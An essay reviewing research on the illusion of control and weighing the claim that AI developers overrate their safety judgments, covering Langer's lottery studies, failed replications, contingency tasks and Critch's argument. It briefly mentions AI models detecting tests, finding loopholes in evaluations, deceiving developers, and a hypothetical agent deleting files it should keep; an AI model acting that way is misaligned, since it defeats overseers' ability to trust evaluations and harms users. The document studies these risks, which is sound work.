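# The Illusion of Control in AI Developers' Safety Judgments

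## The illusion of control and the claim about AI developers

The illusion of control is the tendency to overestimate one's influence over outcomes. For example, some craps players throw the dice hard when they need a high number and softly when they need a low one. The American psychologist Ellen Langer named the effect in 1975, and researchers have since looked for it in lotteries, in laboratory tasks with buttons and lights, and among financial traders. More recently, some people who study the risks of AI have applied the idea to companies that train advanced AI models. They worry that the people who build a powerful system will believe they control it when they do not, and that ordinary features of the job, such as having built the system themselves, will strengthen that belief.

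The claim about AI developers concerns a particular error with a particular cause. The psychology behind it, including the definition of the illusion of control, is less clear-cut than its place in textbooks suggests.

### Two senses of the term

Langer (1975), in *The Illusion of Control*, defined the illusion as a person's expectancy of success that is "inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". She predicted that competition, choice, familiarity and involvement, features of skilled tasks known as skill cues, would make people overconfident when present in games of chance, and she reported six studies in support. Skill cues are relevant in darts, where practice raises the score, but they give a lottery player no information about the odds.

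Langer's definition concerns the chance of success. Many people who use the phrase mean something broader, namely a belief that one's action makes a difference when it makes none, or makes less than one thinks. Psychologists measure the difference an action makes by its contingency, written Δp:

Δp = P(outcome, if one acts) − P(outcome, if one does not act)

A person can have an illusion of control in one of these senses but not the other. In *The multidimensionality of illusory judgments*, Presson (1997) used a task in which a light came on in 75% of the trials when the participant pressed a key and in 75% of the trials when she did not, so Δp was zero. A participant who expects the light three times out of four has no illusion by Langer's definition, because her expectancy is correct, but she is wrong about her influence if she thinks that pressing the key helps to bring the light on. Another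 participant might know that the key does nothing and still have an inflated expectancy, such as expecting the light nine times out of ten.

People do believe they influence outcomes when they don't. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events*, a study of how spider-fearful people perceive time, describes the usual pattern in tasks where participants press one of two buttons and then see a happy or sad face. When the happy face appears 75% of the time whichever button they press, participants report some control over it. When it appears 25% of the time, they report little or none, although Δp is zero in both cases.

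Presson also found that judgments of performance and judgments of contingency do not rise and fall together. In a first study, 91 women students did the key-and-light task along with die-tossing and coin-flipping tasks, and a factor analysis (a method for finding which answers vary together) sorted their answers into two groups. A second study with 182 women again separated the two kinds of judgment. These samples are narrow, but the distinction would matter even if everyone who made one error also made the other. Other researchers use the term more broadly. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?* lists definitions from gambling research that range from a belief in one's own strategies to superstitious ritual. A definition that works for AI has to cover both of the main senses: overestimating one's influence over an outcome, or overestimating one's chance of success through that influence.

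A hypothetical case shows why a lab should care which sense is meant. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 2 of every 10,000 conversations with a filter running. The filter catches nothing, so the rate would be the same without it, and the rate is low only because hardly anyone has yet tried to extract such an answer. Staff could predict the rate correctly and still be wrong to credit the filter for it, and they couldn't discover that mistake from the harm figures until determined attackers arrived.

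### Neighbouring errors

People arguing about AI labs usually use the word "overconfidence", which covers several things. *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three of them, with examples from quizzes and tests of general knowledge. A student who thinks he got five questions right, but got three, has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she came top of a class in which half the students beat her has overplaced herself. Overprecision is being too certain. When people are asked many questions such as the length of the Nile, and give a range they are 90% sure contains each answer, their ranges are so narrow that fewer than half contain the true answer.

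Moore and Healy classify an inflated sense of control as a form of overestimation, so evidence of overprecision or overplacement among AI developers would not by itself be evidence of an illusion of control. In fact, Moore and Healy report that on difficult tasks, people overestimate how well they did while believing that they did worse than others. If judging the safety of an AI model is a difficult task, we might expect staff to overrate their own safeguards and still think a rival's are better.

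Optimism bias is the tendency to think oneself less at risk than one's peers of things like cancer, divorce or a car accident. It does not require believing that one can influence the outcome; people can feel safe from a disease without thinking they have done anything to prevent it. Trust in automation concerns the machine rather than one's influence over it. An engineer who stops checking an automated monitor because it has rarely been wrong may trust it too much. If she believes that her own adjustments made the monitor reliable, and they did not, she has an illusion of control. An observer in a working lab would find the two hard to tell apart, since both end with nobody checking the monitor.

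### What a lab has to judge

Before a lab releases a model, its staff must estimate whether the model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a weapon or by acting against its instructions. They must also judge whether safeguards work, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests or screening its answers with software. Somebody then decides whether to release the model, hold it back or restrict who can use it. These are all safety judgments because, even if nobody writes down a number, they rest on an estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm or how well a safeguard prevents it.

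Langer's skill cues are present in AI developers' work. Developers choose the training data and the tests, and often the threshold for passing. They may spend months working with a model before anyone outside the lab sees it. The people who assess a safeguard may also have built it, and they compete with other labs.

The main difficulty in applying the idea to AI labs is that developers, unlike lottery players, do influence the outcome, often a great deal. Someone who has worked on a filter for months may well know its weak points better than any outsider, so developers' familiarity and involvement are partly real evidence. They mislead only if they raise confidence more than the accompanying knowledge justifies, or raise it about things the developers' work does not affect, such as what strangers will try once the model is public.

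### Critch's argument

In 2018 the AI researcher Andrew Critch drafted an overview of cognitive biases that he expected to impair assessments of AI risk. He wrote it for a research agenda, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, but left it out after a prospective coauthor objected that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. He published the passage separately after May 2023, saying he still thought it was accurate.

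Critch was concerned with what he called prepotent AI, meaning a system that, once deployed, would transform the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did, without humanity collectively being able to stop it. Developers might deploy such a system without realising what it was. He argued that this would most obviously happen if there were no well-developed science of assessing prepotence at the time. Developers would then have to interpret their experimental findings by intuition, which is prone to systematic biases. He put the illusion of control first on his list of biases because prepotence is by definition a loss of human control.

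Critch then considered how a team that knows or suspects that its system is prepotent might overrate the system's alignment, meaning here its compatibility with human survival. The illusion of control is again a possible cause, along with four other biases. The team may continue with a failing design because it has already invested in it (escalation of commitment), come to like the system through long exposure to it (the mere-exposure effect), or think its own system safer than other people's (optimism bias). It may also misjudge how much is at stake because intuition responds poorly to orders of magnitude (scope insensitivity). Critch also allowed that the system could deceive its developers, so that even an unbiased team might overrate its alignment.

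The condition about missing science is the strongest part of the argument, and it still holds. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that models can now often detect when they are being tested, and that their tendency to find loopholes in evaluations has become a leading concern among evaluation designers. Both behaviors make test results harder to trust. Developers have many more tests than in 2018, but they still need judgment to decide what a passed test means.

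The step from there to the illusion of control is weaker. In the experiments "control" means one person's influence over a light or a lottery ticket, while in the definition of prepotence it means humanity's collective power to stop a machine. Using the same word for both doesn't make evidence about the first apply to the second. A developer could judge her own influence over a model's training accurately and still be quite wrong about whether governments and companies could shut the model down later.

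Because of psychology's replication crisis, in which many well-known experiments gave different results when repeated, Critch looked for biases that had reproduced well. For the illusion of control he cited a 1996 meta-analysis by Presson and Benassi, which pooled 53 experiments from 29 articles. But Presson criticized that literature in a dissertation finished a year later under Benassi's supervision. Presson pointed out that Langer never asked her participants how much control they thought they had, and that she and nearly everyone after her inferred the illusion from a difference between two groups, without checking either group's expectations against the true odds. Presson added that the meta-analysis found smaller effects where experimenters asked about control directly.

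Direct attempts to replicate the work also supported it less than Critch supposed, and the evidence for the bias was already in dispute when he chose it. The blog post *the illusion of the illusion of control* (2015) quotes a 1995 article by Kühberger and colleagues, who ran four experiments to replicate Langer's finding and a related one, and failed in all four. After Critch wrote his draft, Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2020), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, reported 17 experiments with 10,825 participants and concluded that choice does not seem to cause the illusion. Choice is only one skill cue, so familiarity and involvement could still cause it, and those arguably matter more in a lab.

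### Five premises

Critch listed plausible hazards but did not claim to have shown that AI developers suffer from any of them. Davies and Roy-Stang reviewed a longer list in *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025). They were also cautious, and proposed studies to test whether the biases operate as predicted in AI work. The laboratory findings support the conclusion that developers are systematically overconfident about safety only if five things are true.

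1. The effect is real. At least one of the skill cues found in labs must cause people to overrate their influence or their chances. The claim could survive the loss of choice if involvement or familiarity still had the effect.

2. It persists where people have skill and partial control. Most of the classic tasks offered no control at all. Moore and Healy cite studies in which people with a high degree of control underestimated it, so the error may shrink or change sign as real influence grows.

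3. It reaches judgments about safety. A bet of a few cents is a long way from a decision to release a model. Presson cites an experiment by Dunn and Wilson in which people were less prone to the illusion when the consequences of a risky decision were high. He also cites work by Gollwitzer and Kinney suggesting that people still weighing whether to act are less prone to it than people already working towards a chosen goal. The first finding is reassuring about labs. The second is less so, if a team has committed itself to a launch date before the safety assessment begins.

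4. It survives review by colleagues and organisations. A lab's decision passes through many hands, and a reviewer who had no part in building a safeguard lacks the builder's involvement. But reviewers inside the same company share the familiarity and the competition, and they may depend on the builders for most of what they know.

5. Other errors do not cancel it. People also overestimate some dangers: Moore and Healy list the risks of cancer and of injury in a terrorist attack among the unlikely events that people rate as too likely. Davies and Roy-Stang note that repeated headlines about AI catastrophe could push estimates of danger up, just as repeated assurances from companies could push them down. Critch granted that developers might overestimate risk, but thought this was not holding AI development back, perhaps because researchers in the field were well funded and generally optimistic.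 That was an impression, with no measurement behind it.

If the first premise is false, there is no effect to extend to AI developers. If the fourth or fifth is false, individual developers would still be biased but the lab's final decision would be sound, which is much less alarming. Comparing the labs' safety judgments with what people later found mainly helps assess the last two premises, and even a poor record would not show that the illusion of control was the cause.

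### Whether "overconfident" is the right word

One participant in an online forum about AI risk objected to framing the claim in terms of overconfidence, because "overconfident" often means no more than "wrong". The participant argued that if everyone who builds AI lowered their confidence across the board, their safety decisions would probably change very little, because their mistakes are more specific. On this view, some developers are, if anything, underconfident about how to model future systems, so they wait and see. Others believe that early advanced AI will help solve the problems of later AI. The participant thought this belief was mistaken but did not see it as a sign of general overconfidence.

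Suppose a developer puts the chance of serious harm from a model at 2% and would withhold the model at 10%. Doubling the estimate to allow for overconfidence gives 4%, so the developer would still release it. But if the 2% rests on a false belief that the lab's tests resemble real use, correcting that belief might raise the estimate to 30%. A general warning about overconfidence would not have revealed this mistake.

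Another participant replied that people usually use "overconfident" more broadly, to include the tendency to think well of oneself. That is a fair point about usage, but the broader meaning makes the charge harder to test, because almost any error by a developer can then count as overconfidence.

The illusion of control is a better hypothesis than general overconfidence because it specifies where errors should occur. It predicts that developers will overrate safeguards they designed more than equally informed colleagues do, and that the gap will widen as developers become more involved, even if they learn nothing new. If developers and equally informed outsiders make the same mistake to the same degree, they share a false belief about AI, and the remedy is to correct it.

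## Lottery and card experiments on choice, familiarity and involvement

Langer's six 1975 studies all used games of pure chance. In each, she varied one or two skill cues and looked for signs of confidence, by asking people how confident they felt or by watching what they did with a bet or a lottery ticket.

| Study | Skill cue | What differed between groups | Sign of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
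| 1 | Competition | A confident or a nervous opponent at cards | Size of bets |
| 2 | Choice | Picking a lottery ticket or receiving one | Price asked for the ticket |
| 3 | Choice, familiarity | Picking a ticket or receiving one; letters or strange symbols on it | Refusal to swap for better odds |
| 4 | Practice, involvement | Practice or none at a new game; playing in person or by proxy | Stated confidence |
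| 5 | Involvement over time | When lottery players at a racetrack gave their answer | Stated confidence |
| 6 | Involvement | Learning three ticket numbers over several days or all at once | Stated confidence; refusal to swap for better odds |

In Study 1, as Presson describes it, 36 men played cards against a confederate of the experimenter. Each player drew a card, the higher card won, and the men could bet up to 25 cents a round. They bet more when the confederate was shy and twitching, in a jacket too small for him, than when he was well dressed and outgoing, although his manner could not affect which card he drew.

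In Study 2, the best known, office workers bought a $1 lottery ticket with a picture of a football player on it. Twenty-seven picked their own ticket, and 26 took the one the experimenter handed them. Langer matched each assigned ticket to one that a chooser had picked, so neither group had better-looking tickets. Just before the draw, the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back. Clark and Wohl (2021) report in *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* that the average asking price was $8.67 among those who had chosen their ticket and $1.96 among those who had not.

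In Study 6, every player received a lottery ticket with three numbers, but some learned their numbers over successive days and others learned them all at once. On the day of the draw, the experimenter offered to exchange each ticket for one in another lottery with obviously better odds. Of the players who had learned their numbers over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others. Those who had learned their numbers gradually also said they were more confident of winning.

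### Why people hold on to a ticket

If a lottery ticket matters to its owner only for what it might win, the lowest price she should accept is

price = chance of winning × prize.

In a small repeat of Study 2, reported in *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation* (1996), Nichols, Stich and colleagues gave 30 people a ticket each for a $30 prize. Half picked from three tickets and half took the one they were offered. About five minutes later, the choosers asked for an average of $6.29 for their tickets and the others for $1.60. If people price a ticket at the prize multiplied by their perceived chance of winning, the choosers were acting as if they had a 21% chance and the others as if they had 5%.

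But people can ask a high price for a ticket for reasons unrelated to its odds, the simplest being that they like it. Klusowski and colleagues point out that Langer's tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so someone choosing a ticket could have picked a favourite player and been reluctant to sell. Matching the tickets across groups does not remove this problem, because people who were assigned the same tickets did not get to pick a player they liked.

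Regret could also explain why people who picked their own tickets asked more for them. Someone who sells a ticket for $2 and sees it win will feel foolish, probably more so if she picked it herself. She may hold out for a high price to avoid that feeling, even though she knows her odds are the same as everyone else's. The same worry could stop her from swapping her ticket for one with better odds. Clark and Wohl add that people ask more for things once they own them. But both of Langer's groups owned their tickets, so ownership explains the gap only if picking a ticket makes it feel more like one's own.

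A few extreme answers can also distort an average price. Nichols and colleagues showed 77 observers a video of one person taking part in their lottery and asked them to predict the price he would ask for his ticket. The average prediction was $7.82 when he chose his ticket and $9.37 when he did not. After the researchers dropped every prediction above $15, the averages became $4.62 and $3.47, which reversed the order. Neither difference was statistically significant. Langer's groups had only 26 or 27 people each, so a handful of large demands could have similarly distorted her averages.

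The extra confidence players reported in Study 6 is better evidence of a false belief than any selling price, because regret and liking do not obviously make people say they expect to win.

### The two meta-analyses

Presson and Benassi's meta-analysis, which Critch relied on, reported a positive effect overall. A later meta-analysis, Stefan and David's *Recent developments in the experimental investigation of the illusion of control* (2013), also found a positive effect, averaging 0.62 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.75). Psychologists would usually call that a moderate to large effect. If people's answers follow a bell curve, it means that the average person exposed to a skill cue shows more confidence than about 73% of people without one.

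These averages pool experiments that used different cues, asked different questions and defined the illusion differently. The confidence interval measures uncertainty about the average, but gives little information about how much the effect varies between kinds of experiment. If the true effects varied around 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.3, 95% of them would lie between roughly 0 and 1.2. Choice could then have no effect while another cue had a very large one.

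Publication bias is a more serious worry because it could inflate every number that goes into the average. In an experiment the size of Langer's Study 2, a difference must reach about 0.55 standard deviations to be statistically significant. With 15 people in each group, as in the repeat by Nichols and colleagues, the threshold is about 0.75. If researchers published only significant results in the expected direction, small experiments on an effect that did not exist would still produce a literature full of differences of 0.55 and above. The average would be close to Stefan and David's 0.62. This does not show that publication bias produced their average, but it means that the narrow interval around it offers little reassurance. Large experiments are a much better check when researchers commit to a plan in advance and report the results whatever they are.

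### Attempts to repeat the ticket study

Kühberger, Perner and colleagues had already raised the worry about publication bias in *Choice or No Choice* (1995). After their four replications failed, they looked for earlier repeats of Study 2 in social psychology and decision research and found none. They suggested that the two positive reports, Langer's and the one by Nichols and colleagues, might be exceptions in "a sea of unreported failures to replicate". They also allowed that the effect might be real but volatile, appearing only under some unidentified combination of conditions.

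Nichols, Stich and Leslie (1995), in *Choice Effects and the Ineffectiveness of Simulation*, replied that unpublished successful replications were as likely as unpublished failed ones, and that a sound failed replication might even be easier to publish. This is hard to accept, because psychology journals have strongly favoured positive results. They also suggested, more plausibly at the time, that the difference in results could be cultural, since Kühberger's participants were presumably Austrian while Langer's were American, and Americans may be readier to credit outcomes to individuals.

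Other small studies gave conflicting results. Clark and Wohl report that the Quebec psychologist Robert Ladouceur and his team struggled to reproduce Langer's effects on confidence and betting with coins and dice, and got inconclusive results even from regular gamblers. *The Deployment of Personal Luck* (Wohl and Enzle, 2002) found in a study of 50 people that having a choice raised both their sense of personal luck and their perceived chance of winning. Samples this small miss real effects about as easily as they exaggerate weak ones, so a few dozen more participants on either side would not have resolved the disagreement.

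### Whether choice causes the belief or reveals it

Klusowski and colleagues initially expected the choice effect to be robust. In their first experiment, 794 people either chose three numbers from 1 to 6 or received three at random, and won 20 cents if the computer drew one of them. Choosers rated their likelihood of winning at 5.49 on average on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.45 for the others. The researchers then tried bets instead of ratings, a roulette wheel instead of numbers, and odds that were hard to work out or undisclosed. In two further experiments, they used identical-looking chocolates and asked people how much they would enjoy theirs. Choosers were not reliably more optimistic in any of these nine experiments. The differences ranged from −0.16 to 0.15 standard deviations and were negative about as often as positive.

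Studies 10 and 11 tested whether the bets and ratings were too crude to detect an illusion by adding conditions in which choice really helped. In Study 10, people had 50 cents and could bet any part of it on a number from 1 to 6. For half of them, every number had a 35% chance of winning, so choosing was useless, and choosers and non-choosers both bet 18 cents on average. For the other half, the chances ranged from 10% to 60%, and participants knew the chance for each number. Choosers could take the best number, and they bet an average of 25 cents, compared with 20 cents for people given a number at random. In Study 11, which used chocolates, choosing raised expected enjoyment from 6.04 to 7.84 on a nine-point scale when labels gave the flavours, but had no reliable effect when the chocolates were unlabelled.

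The measures did respond when choice gave people real control, but they may have been too insensitive to detect a small illusion. In Study 10, taking the best number instead of a random one raised the chance of winning by 25 percentage points, yet people bet only five cents more. If bets rise in proportion to the perceived chance of winning, a false belief that choosing adds three points would raise bets by less than a cent, which an experiment of that size could not detect.

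A small difference did appear when the researchers asked for probabilities. In Studies 12 to 15, the computer hid a $1 bonus in one of two, three or four identical boxes, and participants estimated the chance that their box held it. In Study 13, which used three boxes, participants who chose their box estimated 35.6% on average, and those who were assigned one estimated 32.1%. The other three experiments found gaps of about two percentage points in the same direction. Between 76% and 85% of participants gave the correct probability, so a minority produced the whole difference. The difference also depended on how the question was asked. In Study 15, some participants could answer only that their box was more likely, equally likely or less likely to win than the others. About 5% of those who chose their box and 7% of those who were assigned one answered "more likely".

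The gap of a few points in probabilities could appear even if choosing changes nobody's mind, so it is not necessarily a smaller version of Langer's effect. For example, suppose 100 people face three boxes. Seventy of them think each box has a one-in-three chance. The other 30 have a hunch about the middle box and give it 50%, with 25% for each of the others.

1. Let everyone choose. The 30 with a hunch take the middle box and report 50%. The rest report 33%, whichever box they take. The average is about 38%.
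2. Now assign the boxes at random. Only ten of the 30 get the middle box and report 50%, while the other 20 report 25%. The average over all 100 people is about 33%.
3. Choosers therefore look five points more confident, although each person believes exactly what he or she believed at the start.

To separate the two explanations, Klusowski and colleagues looked at the rating each person gave their highest-rated box, whether or not they held it, rather than only the rating of the box they held. In the example, that rating is 38% before anyone has a box and stays at 38% after either choosing or random assignment. If choosing created a belief, people who had started with no hunch would begin to favour the box they had picked, and the rating would rise above 38% only among choosers.

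The researchers noticed the pattern while re-examining Studies 12 to 15, then ran Studies 16 and 17 with the comparison planned in advance. Separate groups gave their estimates before getting a box, after choosing one or after being assigned one. In Study 16, the average estimate for the top-rated box was 39.9% before selection, 38.4% after choice and 39.7% after assignment. In Study 17, the averages were 38.0%, 37.3% and 40.6%. Choosers gave slightly lower estimates than the other groups in both studies, whereas an illusion caused by choice would have made their estimates higher.

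Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated Study 17 with 3,064 people in the United States. They counted a participant as holding an irrational belief if he or she gave any box a chance outside 33–34%, despite having read that all three had equal chances. The rates were

- 20.7% among people who answered before getting a box,
- 22.2% among those who received a box at random,
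- 22.0% among those who chose one.

In the original Study 17, the rates by the same count were 24%, 36% and 19%, so the higher rate among choosers there was probably noise. The American sample also makes it hard to attribute the failures to Austrian culture. The count is coarse, because it misses anyone who already favoured a box and came to favour it more strongly. The results also don't rule out that choosing raises the odds of an irrational belief by about a fifth compared with random assignment, or a third compared with answering beforehand. But the best estimates of the effect of choosing are close to zero, while some personal traits did predict such a belief. People were more likely to give unequal chances if they scored higher on a scale of passive superstition, with items such as whether horoscopes are right too often to be coincidence, or if they had more symptoms of problem gambling.

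Clark and Wohl accept that choosing changes very little, but ask whether Klusowski and colleagues have misrepresented Langer's claim. They read Langer as saying only that choice is one of several things that can amplify an existing sense that the game is more than chance. Lottery players who choose birthdays, for example, already think of those numbers as special. This reading makes Langer's claim much weaker. If choice amplified such beliefs, the top-rated box should have scored higher among choosers, and it did not.

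Selection may still matter in a lab. Klusowski and colleagues cite Tong, Feiler and Ivantsova (2018), who showed that people are too optimistic about what they choose because they tend to choose options they already overestimate. A team that picks the most promising of five filters may well overrate it for this reason. The error is in the team's estimates, so having someone else make the final decision using the same estimates would not correct it.

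### Familiar cards and stated odds

Langer's Study 3 is the usual evidence that familiar materials inflate confidence. Each of the 52 participants, divided into four groups, held one of 26 lottery tickets, marked with either letters or unfamiliar symbols, and knew that one ticket would win. Two days before the draw, an experimenter telephoned and offered to exchange the ticket for one with a 1-in-21 chance of winning. People whose tickets had letters were less willing to accept, as were people who had chosen their ticket.

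Chodzyńska and Polak, in *Information about objective probability of a lottery and the illusion of control* (2020), tested the effect of familiarity in Poland by asking people directly about their chances of winning. In their first experiment, 120 students each picked one of 25 cards, showing either familiar letters or unfamiliar runes. Before a computer drew the winner, they moved a slider from 0% to 100% to show how much they believed they would win. The average was close to 31% with either kind of card, so familiarity made no visible difference.

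One possible reason was that the Polish alphabet has 32 letters. Langer's familiar tickets formed a complete set, and participants might trust such a set more because no winning letter could be missing from the table. So Chodzyńska and Polak ran a second experiment with another 120 students and all 32 letters. Letters and runes again gave similar averages, one 26% and the other 24%. These experiments were considerably larger than Langer's, but they could still have missed a difference of seven or eight points.

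Stating the odds had a much clearer effect. Half of the students in the first experiment saw a sentence in bold red giving the chance of winning as 4%. Their average belief that they would win was 22%, compared with 40% among students who knew only that one of the 25 cards would win. In the second experiment, the researchers wrote instead that one person in 32 would win, and drew 32 figures with one in red. That reduced the average from 36% to 14%, still above the true chance of just over 3%.

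Students who saw the odds still rated their own chances of winning well above them. They had mostly understood the odds. In the second experiment, those who had seen them put the objective chance at 3.5% on average, which was almost exactly right. Chodzyńska and Polak call the remaining gap "textbook illusion of control". It may be, but students asked how much they *believe* they will win may report hope as well as probability. Because every student picked a card in person, the experiments cannot show that choosing or handling the card produced the gap.

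Some published experiments have found an effect of familiarity. Chodzyńska and Polak mention a 1992 experiment by Bouts and Van Avermaet in which people drew cards against the experimenter and, in one condition, bet more with ordinary playing cards than with cards bearing Egyptian motifs. Practice makes people familiar with the task itself, not just the look of the materials. In Study 4, Langer let some people practise on a device that *The skill element in decision making under uncertainty* compares to a roulette wheel, and they became more confident although practice could not help them. A more recent experiment, mainly about involvement, also tested practice, using dice.

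### Rolling the dice in person

Researchers after Langer usually made people more involved by giving them something to do, such as throwing a die. Filippin and Crosetto (2015), in *Click'n'Roll*, did this with 331 people, mostly students, in Jena, Germany. Each participant saw 100 numbered boxes on a screen and decided how many to collect, earning 10 cents for each. One box contained a bomb, and anyone who collected it lost all their earnings. Someone who collected k boxes had a (100 − k)% chance of keeping the money, so the experimenters could subtract each person's true odds from the odds that person stated.

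The experiment had four versions. In the first, the basic one, the computer collected boxes automatically until the participant pressed a button, and an experimenter rolled two dice at the end to place the bomb. In the second, the participant rolled the dice. In the third, the participant also rolled, but got the dice at the start and had two minutes to practise. In the fourth, the participant had to click to collect each box, and the experimenter rolled the dice.

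| Version | Average boxes collected | Stated minus true chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 49.2 | +1.0 points |
| Participant rolls | 50.3 | +0.8 points |
| Participant practises, then rolls | 49.2 | +0.3 points |
| Participant clicks for each box | 47.1 | −1.7 points |

None of the differences was statistically significant. Judging by the spread of answers, the experiment could rule out an average increase of more than about five points from rolling the dice and about three points from clicking. That excludes a large illusion, but not one of a few points, as in the box experiments.

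Filippin and Crosetto concluded that real money eliminates the illusion, and that psychologists find it because they often use imaginary stakes. But they had no group playing for imaginary stakes, so they could not test whether money made the difference. Klusowski and colleagues later found no effect of choice on unpaid ratings or with imaginary chocolates either, which suggests that the effect's absence does not depend on paying people for good decisions.

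Another 1975 experiment, by the psychologist Camille Wortman, is closer to the other meaning of the illusion, a false belief in one's influence. According to Nichols and colleagues' reply to Kühberger, participants put a red and a blue marble in a coffee can, knowing which colour stood for the prize they wanted. Either they or the experimenter then drew one without looking. People who drew the marble themselves felt significantly more able to influence its colour. Nichols and colleagues present this as an effect of choice, but a blind draw is at least as much a case of involvement. Filippin and Crosetto asked people about their chance of winning, not their influence, so their results do not contradict Wortman's.

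### Paying for control

If people believed that rolling the die themselves improved their odds, they should be willing to pay for it. In an experiment by Charness and Gneezy (2010) that Filippin and Crosetto summarise, 68% of participants preferred to roll the die themselves when this was free, but only 9% did when it cost 5% of the money they had been given. If people who wanted control thought it made winning more likely, they should also have invested more than people who didn't want it, but they did not.

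Li (2011) also asked participants whether having control would improve their chances. Fewer than 5% thought it would, even among those who chose to have it. Some paid to avoid picking the numbers, and some paid to let a coin decide who would pick them. In Poon (2011), most people were indifferent when offered control of a lottery at prices up to a dollar. Similarly, when Klusowski and colleagues gave 152 people the option of having the experimenters pick a chocolate for them at random, 69% took it.

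Most people who took control in these experiments when it was free seem to have done so because they liked having it or saw no reason to refuse, not because they thought it would help them win. This is a reason to be cautious when interpreting behaviour at an AI lab. If a manager insists on approving every release, we cannot tell from that alone whether she overrates her own influence on safety or just dislikes leaving decisions to others.

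### Verdicts on the separate cues

**Choice.** There is now strong evidence that choosing among identical options does not by itself raise people's estimate of their chances by more than a trivial amount. The small remaining gaps are better explained by what people believed beforehand. Klusowski and colleagues did not ask whether choosers felt they had influenced the outcome, so people may still have felt a false sense of influence without expecting better results. Letting AI developers pick their own tests and thresholds is a poor reason to expect an illusion of control, though which tests they pick may well be a concern.

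The evidence that familiarity has an effect is weak, but the evidence against it is also weaker than the evidence against an effect of choice. The two Polish experiments were about how a card looked, and the only Jena experiment on practice gave people two minutes with a pair of dice. Neither is much like a developer spending a year with an AI model, where there is something real to learn.

Of the three cues, involvement remains the least settled. Rolling dice and clicking on boxes did not make people overestimate their chances, but those actions are brief. Langer's players in Study 6 followed their tickets for days and then said they were more confident. A large, planned repeat of that study would be more informative about labs than another lottery with a choice of numbers. Involvement may also change behaviour without any false belief. Martinez, Bonnefon and Hoskens (2009), cited by Klusowski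 and colleagues, attributed greater risk-taking in a gambling game to active involvement, not illusory control. People who act once and see one result also have little chance to form a view of their own influence, unlike those who press a button dozens of times and watch what follows.

Researchers have studied competition much less. Langer found that men bet more against a nervous opponent, but with only 36 participants, the experiment is weak evidence of how rivalry affects companies. The larger bets might reflect a wish to beat a weak-looking rival as much as a belief that he would draw low cards. None of these games gave players any real influence over the outcome, a limitation that Gino, Sharek and Moore set out to remove.

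## Experiments in which people judge the effect of their own actions

In a contingency task, people repeatedly decide whether to act and see what follows, then rate how much difference their action made. Orgaz, Estévez and Matute (2013), in *Pathological gamblers are more vulnerable to the illusion of control*, asked people to imagine being a doctor with an untested medicine called Batatrim. Participants saw, one at a time, the records of 100 patients suffering a painful crisis. For each patient, they clicked "Yes" or "No" to giving the medicine, and the screen showed whether the patient had got over the crisis. At the end, they rated how effective Batatrim had been, from 0 ("Definitely not") to 100 ("Definitely").

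In one experiment, participants chose whether to give simulated patients a medicine called Batatrim, which had no effect. The researchers had programmed 80% of the patients to recover whether or not they received it. A group of 51 ordinary internet users gave it to about 60% of their patients and rated its effectiveness at 57 on average. A second group, 49 people in rehabilitation for pathological gambling, gave it about as often but rated it at 71.

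### The four-cell table

Each trial in such a task falls into one of four cells.

| | Good outcome | No good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Action taken | a | b |
| Action not taken | c | d |

In terms of the cells, the contingency is

Δp = a/(a + b) − c/(c + d)

Matute, Blanco and colleagues note in *Illusions of causality* (2015) that people tend to give extra weight to cell a, the cases in which the action and the good outcome occur together.

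A standard experiment has 40 to 50 trials. In the passive version, participants only watch which patients get the drug and which recover. In the active version, they decide who gets the drug, as the Batatrim doctors did, so their choices determine what evidence they see. A participant who treats every patient leaves cells c and d empty, which makes it impossible to calculate Δp from the results.

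Researchers usually count any average rating reliably above zero as an illusion of control. This standard is lenient because the scale runs from 0 to 100, so people who are merely unsure can only err upwards. Differences between groups who saw different patterns of outcomes are better evidence than how high any one rating is.

### Frequent successes and frequent action

The earliest of these experiments used a button and a light. According to *Success-slope effects on the illusion of control and on remembered success-frequency* (Ejova, Navarro and Delfabbro, 2013), which cites Jenkins and Ward (1965) and Alloy and Abramson (1979), people claimed more control the more often the light came on, as in the tasks with happy and sad faces. Matute and colleagues report that many later experiments found the same pattern.

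Frequent success can greatly increase people's sense of control over outcomes they don't affect. In *Inducing illusory control ensures persistence when rewards fade*, Studer, Geniole and colleagues (2020) had 99 men try to light a bulb by pressing one of two buttons. The bulb came on 75% of the time for some and 25% of the time for the others, whichever button they pressed. The first group rated their control about 30 points higher on a 100-point scale. All the men then entered a rigged contest against a fictitious opponent who kept improving. Each round cost two cents, and they could quit at any time, but the 75% group stayed in for about 18 rounds longer. Their ratings of control did not statistically explain the difference, so frequent success may have kept them playing for some other reason. In a separate experiment with 70 adults and no opponent, ratings did predict persistence, with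 people playing about 12 more trials for every 10 points of control they reported.

How often people act also affects their judgments. Among Orgaz and colleagues' participants, those who gave Batatrim more often rated it more highly (a correlation of 0.42). Belief in the drug could explain this, since people who believe in a drug will use it more. But experimenters have also controlled how often a useless drug was given, including in passive tasks where participants only watched, and people who saw more patients take it judged it more effective.

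Both drivers fill cell a. When the action makes no difference, the expected number of trials in which it coincides with a good outcome is

a = number of trials × P(action) × P(good outcome).

Matute and colleagues describe an experiment in which the action and the good outcome each occurred in either 80% or 20% of trials. For 100 trials, the formula gives these numbers of coincidences:

| | Good outcome in 80% | Good outcome in 20% |
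|---|---|---|
| Action in 80% | 64 | 16 |
| Action in 20% | 16 | 4 |

Δp is zero in all four conditions. The illusion was strongest where both frequencies were high.

Suppose a team writes a safety patch for an AI agent that sometimes deletes files it should keep. The team applies the patch to 40 of its next 50 builds, and 90% of the builds with the patch and 90% of those without it have no incidents.

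| | No incident | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| Patch applied | 36 | 4 |
| Patch not applied | 9 | 1 |

Δp = 36/40 − 9/10 = 0.9 − 0.9 = 0

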